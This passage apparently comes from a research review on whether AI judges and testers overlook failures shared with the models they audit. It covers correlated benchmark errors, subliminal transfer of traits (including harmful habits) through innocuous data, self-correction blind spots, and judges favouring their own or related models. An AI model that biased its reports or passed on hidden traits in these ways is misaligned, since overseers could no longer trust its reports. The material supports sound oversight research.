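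Different patterns of error can produce the same CAPA score. The two models in the example might both be right on 72% of questions, both wrong on 12%, and choose the same wrong option on 50% of the questions they both get wrong. Or they might both be right on 70%, both wrong on 10%, and choose the same wrong option on 80% of those. CAPA would be 0.37 in both cases, but Kim's agreement rate would be 50% in the first and 80% in the second.

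Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 23 reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. The average rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the reasoning tasks. Most of the other measures they tried also rose, but one, a distance between the models' probability distributions, showed no clear trend.

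The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) than among base models. A side experiment on architecture gives an idea of the magnitudes involved. It compared two Falcon models from the same developer, one a transformer and the other built on a different design called Mamba, with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy.

| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned |
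|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama, Mistral | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama, Mistral | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.17, 0.16 |

Before instruction tuning, the two Falcon models were the most alike. Afterwards, the Falcon transformer was more like its competitors than like the other Falcon. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers tune their models on similar instruction data. The comparison covers only a handful of models, but it fits the idea that post-training makes models from different companies more alike. Post-training also shapes most of the behaviour an audit looks for.

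### Questions that every model gets wrong

A developer with a panel of testers needs to know how often all of them fail at once. The correlation between pairs of testers isn't enough to determine this, as the earlier example of nine testers showed.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (June 2026), Chen proves that pairwise statistics cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. The study measures this directly by running 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and small open models, and counting the questions that all of them got wrong. No system that picks among the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right on those questions.

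| Test | Questions that all models missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Harder competition maths | 13 of 298 (4.4%) | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Programming problems | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | up to about 3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The programming test used 18 models and the multiple-choice science test used 52. The last two rows come from the same set of questions, GPQA-Diamond. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, had the models answer in their own words, and used a panel of five language models to mark the answers. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and there was now a block of questions that no model could answer.

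Multiple-choice tests hide joint failure because at least one model will usually guess correctly. If only ten of the 52 models guessed blindly among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. Inventing a scenario in which a model might misbehave is an open-ended task with no options to guess from, so the free-response row is the better analogy for a search for failures. However, AI models marked the free-response answers, and their shared errors could make that row's result too high or too low.

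Chen then tested whether pairwise correlations would have predicted the result. A standard statistical model fitted to them predicted 2.1% for the first maths test, but the observed figure was 5.2%. The prediction was right for two models and fell further short as more models were added, as would happen if some questions made every model fail together. The size of the gap is uncertain (the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted is 1.7 to 3.4), and Chen discloses that an earlier version of the analysis put the ratio at 32 because it used the wrong kind of correlation.

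All of these findings rest on small counts, and some of the counted mistakes could be marking errors. Chen's first marking program misread wordy answers, which shifted one model's accuracy by 26 points, and Chen had to mark everything again.

In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them. The correlations were 0.53 and 0.46 on a mix of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Repeated answers from the best single model had much more correlated errors (0.80) than answers from six different models of similar accuracy (0.42).

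Models also share errors on rough numerical estimates, where there are no wrong options to choose. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors correlated at 0.59 between two different models and at 0.91 between two answers from one model, so asking a second model helped. Models from the same family did not have distinguishably more similar errors than models from different families.

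In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. But if the error is the gap between a stated probability and what happened, some of the 0.77 is just the unpredictability of events, because a surprise moves every sensible forecaster's error the same way.

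### Ancestry or the exam?

Models can also make the same mistakes because of the test itself. Eckhardt and Lee's result about uneven difficulty applies directly here. CAPA's expected agreement treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally attractive. Suppose two unrelated models each get 95% right on three quarters of the questions and 35% right on the remaining quarter, so each is 80% accurate overall. They will agree on 74% of questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.26. If nine in ten wrong answers on the hard quarter go to one tempting option, agreement rises to 79% and CAPA to 0.41, which is higher than in the earlier worked example.

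Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains the similarity by grouping questions according to how many models got them right. Average similarity was about the same in every group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. Questions within a group are roughly equally hard, so this is decent evidence that difficulty isn't the main cause. Tempting wrong options could still be a cause, because many questions in a group could have them.

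Some wrong answers tempt people as well as models. In *DialToM* (2026), a test of understanding people's states of mind from dialogue, lay participants who answered wrongly tended to choose the same wrong option, which the designers had written to resemble the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

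Such studies can overstate convergence if they set the chance level too low. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, measured the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option. It found 0.65 in Arabic, 0.62 in Japanese and 0.53 in Amharic, and compared these with a chance level of 0.33. But if only three models miss a question and each picks at random among three wrong options, the most popular one gets 0.63 of their answers on average. *FinExam-10K* (2026), on finance exams, calculated chance correctly and still found strong convergence, with a median of 0.92 against 0.61 by chance. It rightly concludes that this kind of convergence doesn't establish a common internal cause.

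Models don't always make the same mistakes. On two visual tasks in *Mind's Eye* (2026), their wrong answers were spread about evenly over the options, and they didn't on any individual question reliably favour the option designed to mislead.

Errors in the answer key could distort the results even more, especially the accuracy effect. If 3% of four-option questions had the wrong answer marked as correct and models otherwise erred independently, two models that know 60% of the true answers would choose the same "wrong" option on 36% of the questions that both miss, barely above the one-third expected by chance. Two models that know 95% would do so on 89%, because most of the questions they both "miss" are ones they answered correctly. Accurate models would therefore appear to share mistakes that are actually errors in the answer key.

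It is unclear how much errors in the answer keys contributed to shared mistakes on the leaderboards. The study of numerical estimates audited its key and flagged 5.5% of items as possible errors. Removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so a bad key was not the main cause there. The effect could be larger with multiple-choice questions and very accurate models. Kim and colleagues warn that better models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct, and that their measure ignores this.

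Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, made the most careful attempt to separate similarity between models from the effects of the test questions. They had 38 models answer ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair, they calculated how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models matched on each question, and used that to set the expected level of shared failure. This keeps a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key from counting as similarity between the pair, because it attracts the other models too. Shared failure still exceeded the expected level by around 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Question difficulty may explain some of this excess, because the expected level uses each model's overall error rate and so doesn't account for hard questions that every model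 fails.

Tieman and Markou's second finding is harder to attribute to the exams. They collected the models' answers to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together, after correcting for character frequencies. Answers with more patterns in common compress better together. Pairs whose answers had less in common by this measure also failed together less on the exams. Excess joint failure fell from 0.167 in the most similar band of pairs to 0.086 in the least similar. With accuracy held fixed, the relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was clearly different from zero on only four. Similarity in meaning did not predict joint failure in the same way.

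Since every pair of models answered the same questions, wrong answer keys and tempting wrong options can't easily explain why some pairs fail together more than others. For the same reason, the company and architecture effects in Kim's regression are more reliable than the headline 60% figure, though they are modest.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found even less evidence of shared blind spots. If models lack the same pieces of knowledge, each model should tend to get the questions that depend on one piece all right or all wrong. Across 24 models, the largest such pattern, apart from overall skill, was a tendency to choose particular answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right under every ordering of the options, the remaining pattern was marginal and came from that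 small model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Researchers agree that near-duplicates fail together, but dispute whether more distantly related models do so noticeably more than unrelated ones.

### From exam answers to missed failures

Even a firm answer on how often models make the same mistakes would describe them answering questions, whereas a tester has to find another model's failures. In the earlier notation, an auditor needs the covariance between f, the target's failure rate, and m, the tester's miss rate. Leaderboards give only the covariance between f and the tester's own failure rate on the same questions. This evidence therefore applies to testing only to the extent that a model overlooks the mistakes it would make itself.

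Suppose a tester misses 50% of the failures it would make itself and 30% of the others. A related tester that would make 80% of the target's failures itself misses 46% of them, while an unrelated tester that would make 50% misses 40%. The 30-point difference in shared mistakes produces only a six-point difference in missed failures because the link between making a mistake and overlooking it is fairly weak in this example. If there were no link, both testers would miss the same share of failures, even if the related tester's exam answers were much more similar to the target's.

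The link should be strongest for factual errors. A judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct, and both Kim and Goel found that AI judges favour models whose answers resemble their own. The link is much less obvious for misconduct, as the case of the 120 deleted jobs suggested.

There is one small piece of evidence on whether models can provoke failures in related models. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test about nonverbal behaviour in young children, has 896 questions, each with two wrong options written by a Qwen model and one written by an expert. If models were better at rejecting wrong answers written by a related model, the Qwen-written options would have made up a smaller share of the Qwen models' errors than of other models' errors. In fact, the expert-written option accounted for 21.0% of the Qwen models' errors and 22.9% of other models' errors,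 so the Qwen-written options misled both groups about equally well. But writing a plausible wrong answer about a toddler's gestures is very different from devising a situation in which an agent would commit fraud.

There is some evidence that a second model can help detect errors that a model repeats every time it answers. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), these errors often differ between models, and adding internal signals from an external model improved their detection in all three model families tested.

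These results are also hard to apply to audits because the failures that worry auditors most are rare, unlike exam mistakes. Most of the figures above describe pairs of models on questions that many models miss. Chen's results suggest that pairwise figures become misleading in the extreme cases where all the models fail together, and 17 maths problems are weak evidence of how a panel of testers would do on deception or sabotage.

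Applying Kim's method to how models behave would give more relevant evidence. Using transcripts labelled by people, as in the controlled experiment proposed earlier, researchers could test whether models from one company misbehave in the same scenarios more often than equally capable models from different companies do. This would measure shared misbehavior, but not whether models overlook it as judges. If the same people also recorded which failures each model missed as a judge, the study would measure how strongly committing a failure is linked to missing it.

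## What related models inherit from one another

Leaderboards show that models from one company fail together somewhat more often than unrelated models do, but they can't show why, because such models usually share every part of their lineage. The component-sharing hypothesis, a term from research on automated decisions, holds that systems built from the same parts tend to produce the same outcomes, including mistakes. Testing it properly requires changing one part while holding the others fixed.

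### The base model and its training text

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pretraining or instruction data causes 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that had turned each into an assistant. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. If the instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same instructions should have similar biases.

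The models grouped mainly by base model rather than by instruction data. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means none, sorting by base model scored 0.104, sorting by instruction data 0.028 and sorting at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained showed the same pattern. Even 0.104 is a loose grouping, however. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, starting weights and training text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

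The result also contrasts with the Falcon comparison by Goel and colleagues, in which instruction tuning made models from different companies give more similar exam answers. Both findings can be true, since a bias in weighing options and a wrong answer about chemistry may come from different stages of training. An auditor who knows only that two models share a base model, or only that they share post-training, can't tell which faults they have in common.

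Models that share only their training text seem to be less alike than models that share a base. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined reward models, which score answers during post-training. Some were built on base models trained on the same text with different pretraining seeds. The seed sets the random choices made in training. These reward models agreed substantially less than those with the same pretraining seed. Two models trained on the same text can evidently still judge differently, especially on material unlike their training data.

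### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, from Anthropic, the non-profit Truthful AI and several universities, reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that never mentions those traits. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

In the basic experiment, researchers make a teacher and a student from the same model. They tell the teacher in a system prompt (standing instructions) that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards any reply that isn't just numbers in the right format. The researchers train the student, a copy of the original model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists, then ask for its favourite animal. They also train a control student on numbers from a teacher with no favourite.

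When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the owl teacher's student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, the Spanish news agency EFE's report on the paper. Across ten animals and trees, students moved considerably towards their teachers' choices. Teachers also passed on harmful habits, and their students encouraged crime and violence even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

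Transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which suggests that the signal lies partly in the order of the numbers. Transfer also occurred mainly when the teacher and student derived from the same model.

Their theoretical result explains why a common starting point could matter. In the simplest case, teacher and student begin with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and one small step of training towards the trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's output then shifts by about J Δ_T, where the matrix J records how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The student now takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If closeness means squared distance, that step points along Δ_S = JᵀJ Δ_T, and so

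Δ_T · Δ_S = |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, the student's weights move in the teacher's general direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever data the student trains on. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the gap between its outputs and the teacher's mostly reflects the difference between the two starting models. The expression is then no longer a square, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

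This covers only one small step, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect persists over many steps, using a small image classifier from the original work. The classifier has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned to read digits, and the student, which started with the same weights, learned only to copy the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then identified 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its updates pointed slightly towards the digit-reading trait in 78% of steps, though they were nearly perpendicular to it on average. Removing that component cut accuracy to 10%, but the student still copied the meaningless outputs just as well.

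The theorem also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but the owl teacher had only a prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such a prompt acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations. A student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a vector that points in a similar direction. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher, nearly all the transfer disappeared. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to Qwen 2.5 did not change its preferences, and preferences for these animals did not transfer to the student either.

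### How reliable the transfer is

Other groups have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies widely. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of training task. In the summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* by Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the teacher's preferred animal, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. With the usual method, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans".

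Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the channel is dependable. LoRA saves compute by leaving the model's weights unchanged and training only a small add-on to them. In their experiments, transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. With one size of add-on, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% without it. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

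Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about full training because they obtained transfer that way in a very small model, Pythia-160M. Their main contribution is varying the relationship between teacher and student one factor at a time. They paired versions of Pythia trained on the same text, in the same or a different order, and versions of OLMo trained on the same or different text. For each pair, they measured how far the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal exceeded a matched control's.

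| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, starting weights but not text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, text order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, the same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, starting weights but not text | 37% | 2.1 points |
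| OLMo, text but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely have put more than about 6% of runs above every control, so some transfer occurred in every row. None of the shared properties is strictly necessary for transfer, contrary to what the original experiments suggested. But the gain was several times larger when teacher and student were the same model. The medians overstate transfer in the weaker pairings because they leave out the many runs that showed none. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped a little more than sharing the starting weights, but either one helped far less than sharing both.

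Tang and colleagues also found that some Pythia models released as having different starting weights did not have them, so they had to train replacements. If labels can be wrong in a research collection built to vary lineage, an auditor relying on a company's description of its models should expect errors too.

Lineage mattered much less when the student learned from more than the teacher's text. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote its own continuations of ordinary text and learned from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. Under this method, preferences transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and teachers from another model transferred them better than the student's own relative in 13. Much of that signal was overt because the teacher's probabilities for animal names were part of what the student learned from. In a variant that used only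 the teacher's most likely words, deleting those names removed almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia.

A company that distils its own models can see all these probabilities, while an outsider copying a rival through its public service may see only text. Successive models from one company could therefore inherit traits through the probabilities, which are the stronger channel. However, these experiments used small models without post-training, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours.

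### Post-training with a shared judge

Reinforcement learning gives a model less to copy, since it learns only from scores on its own answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's hidden preference can pass to a student model through the scores alone. The students, a small Llama model and a small Qwen model, wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. Each student's judge was its own base model, prompted or trained to prefer one animal. Kim and Choi paired each run with another in which the judge preferred a different animal, so that changes common to both runs cancelled out.

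In 17 of the 48 settings the student moved detectably towards its judge's animal. The shifts were small. Two successful settings had transfer scores of 0.022 and 0.082, and a score of 0.035 means that the likelihood ratio between the two animals' names differed by a factor of about 1.07 between the twin runs. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. In several successful settings the student's sampled answers did not change noticeably, but when judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, that disposition did reach the students' answers.

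Judges from the other model family, when given the same preferences, also scored the lists in a biased way, but they favoured different lists, and no transfer was detectable. Models that share a judge could therefore acquire the same fault, at least weakly, and the effect appears to be strongest when the judge is related to them.

Human raters could have a similar effect. If two companies hired the same people to rate answers, or gave different people the same guidelines, both models might learn to please raters in the same way. None of the experiments above varied the raters, so this idea is plausible but untested.

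### Whether unrelated models converge anyway

If all capable models end up thinking alike, a tester from another company would offer little independence. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that as neural networks grow, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute for each input) converge on a common model of reality, even when some networks are trained on images and others on text.

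Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the evidence for convergence is an artefact of network size. Popular measures of overall similarity give wide networks a positive score even if they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between networks, recomputed the score, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours.

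Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence in overall structure is still disputed.

Models with similar representations can still make different decisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the similarity was concentrated in how they process the input, before they reach a decision. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. Untrained networks scored higher in similarity than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), which the paper attributes to their shared architecture. Part of that score may be the artefact that Gröger and colleagues describe. An unrelated tester may therefore process a transcript much as a relative of the target would, yet reach a different verdict.

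### Having a fault and missing it in another model

This research concerns how two models come to share a trait. The experiments provide little evidence on whether a tester or judge with that trait overlooks it in the target model.

The closest evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?*, in which one reward model picked the answer it scored highest from several, and other reward models scored that answer. Reward models with the same pretraining seed as the first overrated answers that exploited its errors, while those with a different seed scored them significantly lower. But these models were scoring the quality of text, not looking for misconduct by a model.

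Kim and Choi's experiment points to the same conclusion, since a judge built on the student's own base model rewarded the outputs that moved the student towards its preference. But this is a bias in scoring. The judge was asked to rate lists of syllables, not to find out whether the student had a favourite animal.

One result suggests that a related model might be better than an unrelated one at detecting a hidden trait. Blank and colleagues tested whether adding a trait's vector to a model helps it predict text produced under that trait. It helped most reliably when the model was predicting its own text. Adding OLMo's vector for a trait to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait. A related model can therefore detect traces that an unrelated model can't, but this requires knowledge of the trait and access to the model's internal activations, which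 a tester that only reads transcripts doesn't have.

Researchers could use subliminal learning to test directly whether sharing a target's bias makes a judge more likely to miss it. They could train one copy of a judge on numbers generated by a biased teacher and another copy on neutral numbers, then have both judge a target with the teacher's bias, using transcripts that people had labelled. The two judges would have nearly the same skill and lineage, so any difference in what they missed would come from the bias. The bias would have to be something a judge might excuse, such as overconfidence or flattery, because a preference for owls wouldn't stop a judge from recognising the word "owl".

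## How models judge their own work and that of similar models

Researchers can test whether a model overlooks mistakes by showing it text that contains a known error and recording whether it objects. The text may come from the model itself, a related model, or an unrelated model that makes similar mistakes. Most of these experiments use maths or factual questions, because researchers can establish which answers are wrong. They test how models judge text, and provide almost no evidence about whether a tester can provoke failures in a related model.

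### Errors in a model's own reply

Early work on self-critique in 2023 found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning unless someone told them which answers were right. Those models are long obsolete, and the work did not explain why they failed. They might not have had the information needed to answer correctly, or they might have had it and not used it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, Tsui wrote the wrong answer into the beginning of the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put the same words in the user's message and the model wrote a fresh reply. In Tsui's example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model stops when the error is in its own reply but explains that the sum is 2 when the error is in the user's message, so it must have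 known the answer.

Tsui measures the difference between the two conditions as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the correct final answer. A model that recovers from 90% of the user's errors and 36% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.36/0.90, or 60%.

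The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The three question sets were 286 trivial questions with slightly wrong answers, 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted reasoning errors, and 448 maths solutions containing real mistakes by language models.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
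| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths, inserted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Maths, real model errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The last column gives the accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. None of these words contains information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

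The test covered only two closed models, both from Anthropic, because few companies let outsiders write the beginning of a closed model's reply. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Both models are now several versions old.

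The name "blind spot" may overstate what Tsui's experiment found. The model still has a reply to write when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is at the end of its own reply, the answer already looks finished. It may therefore stop without correcting an error it could recognize. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the author's role and the position in the conversation separately. The effect of "Wait" fits this explanation, since a model is unlikely to stop right after that word.

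### Why models leave their own errors standing

Tsui traces the effect to post-training data. Ordinary instruction datasets consist of polished answers, and their median example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Two of the three tests were maths tests, but over 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking rather than more maths.

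Models trained to reason had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning that they recovered from their own errors more often than from the user's. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" to the non-reasoning version raised its recovery rate to 86.8%.

Tsui also searched the activations of two small models for a difference between text in the user's message and text in the model's own reply. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the pattern for user text raised its recovery rate on the school maths problems from about 2% to 31%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

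Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They follow how a small disturbance in the model's internal state grows or shrinks as the model writes, and multiply the changes at each step into one matrix. Let ρ be the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The theory says that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, so that errors don't die out. A word like "Wait" is supposed to restore self-correction if the strength of its effect on the internal state exceeds

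(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This formula fails where it is needed, because when ρ is above 1 the threshold is negative and any word should work. To reproduce the "Wait" result, Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ at 0.95, but under their own theorem there is no blind spot at that value. Their measurements are also puzzling, since they report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models before any intervention, exactly Tsui's figure for fourteen, while the four models' individual rates (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. Tsui's explanation from training data is better supported because changing the data changed the behaviour.

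### When a fresh copy helps

If a model misses an error only because the error is in its own reply, the problem is easy to fix by pasting the reply into a new conversation as another author's text or giving it to a fresh copy of the same model. Automated audits already do this by giving the judge the transcript as material to assess. Even a judge identical to the target should therefore avoid most of the effect that Self-Correction Bench measures, though a target that reviews its own conduct within the same conversation would not.

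If a model lacks the knowledge to see an error, changing who the error is attributed to can't help, and neither can a second copy of the model, which lacks the same knowledge. Tsui designed the inserted errors to exclude this case. Most were also errors that the tested model would not have made itself, which may be why it corrected so many of them in the user's message.

Tsui got quite different results by showing each of three small models (with seven or eight billion parameters) real mistakes of its own that it had left uncorrected, presented as if the user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. Leaving out the two hardest sources of maths problems raised the rate to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

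These figures probably understate how well a copy would do as a judge. Tsui counted a success only if the model found the right answer, whereas a judge needs only to notice that something is wrong. The models are also tiny by current standards. Each model was tested on questions it had already failed, so many were simply hard for it, and an unrelated model of equal skill might have failed many of them too. The experiment therefore can't show how much an unrelated judge would add.

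Still, the contrast matters for the question the exam data left open, whether a model overlooks the mistakes it would make itself. The models recovered from most of the errors that someone else had planted, but from very few of their own. Training a model to reason makes it much less likely to skip checking, but a larger share of the mistakes that remain may be ones it can't recognise however often it looks.

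### Preferring one's own answers

Developers use judges to accept or reject answers and to rank answers by competing models. A judge often ranks its own answer highly. This could be favouritism, or its answer could be better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. The gap remained after corrections for answer order and for how generous each judge was in general.

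Removing the written scoring criteria left judges' preference for their own work as strong as before, which suggests that the criteria had not been restraining it. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the preference by about 8%, although one would expect it to grow. Judges therefore favour their own work even when they can't see who wrote it, so hiding names doesn't protect against the bias.

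A model can rate its own answers higher than outside judges do because it uses the same knowledge to write and to judge them. If a model recommends the wrong drug because it has learned a false fact about the drug, it will rate that recommendation highly for the same reason. Instructions to be fair won't remove this kind of self-preference, because it comes from the false fact and not from favoring its own work.

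Self-preference is common but not universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in the GPT judges and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but found almost none in the weaker Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers significantly too low. The bias was small in absolute terms, but good models' scores lie close together, and the bias was about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

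### Judging a relative's answers

Developers who know about self-preference often stop a model from judging its own answers and use another version from the same family instead. *Play Favorites* found that Claude and GPT judges still gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in four families of open models. No judge scored its own output. Each judge saw pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

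Comparing how often a judge supports its own family's answers with how often it supports other families' answers is a misleading way to measure bias, because the result largely reflects the quality of the answers. By this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased (16 percentage points) and Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, did not look biased at all. But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and across the four families the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

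Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support on average, and the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4%. The difference, 7.6 points, can't come from the quality of Qwen's answers, because all the judges saw the same ones. Calculated this way, every family favoured its own:

| Family | Extra support from its own judge |
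|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 7.6 points |
| Qwen | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 3.4 points |

The Llama result seems to contradict *Play Favorites*, though the effect was the smallest of the four, and the two studies used different versions, tasks and scoring.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether the family effect arises because related judges are better at recognizing what is good about their relatives' answers. They had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. Two researchers agreed on 266 of them. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the family effect (a coefficient of 0.382, against 0.370 without them), whereas it should have shrunk if the related judges had been right more often. The human verdicts were noisy, however, so this check can't exclude small differences in quality.

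Familiarity may account for much of the preference for related models' answers. The researchers calculated the probability each judge assigned to the words of each answer, and a typical word in a related model's answer was about twice as probable as one in an unrelated model's. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though the researchers do not claim that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, a judge would be lenient towards a related target because the target's reports are phrased much as the judge would phrase them, which has nothing to do with how the target behaved.

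The judges in this study performed poorly, which limits how far the result generalizes. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Where there was a human consensus, the judges matched it 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict. The average family effect of 6.7 points is modest compared with these errors. Newer judges may be steadier, but this experiment cannot establish whether their family preference is also smaller.

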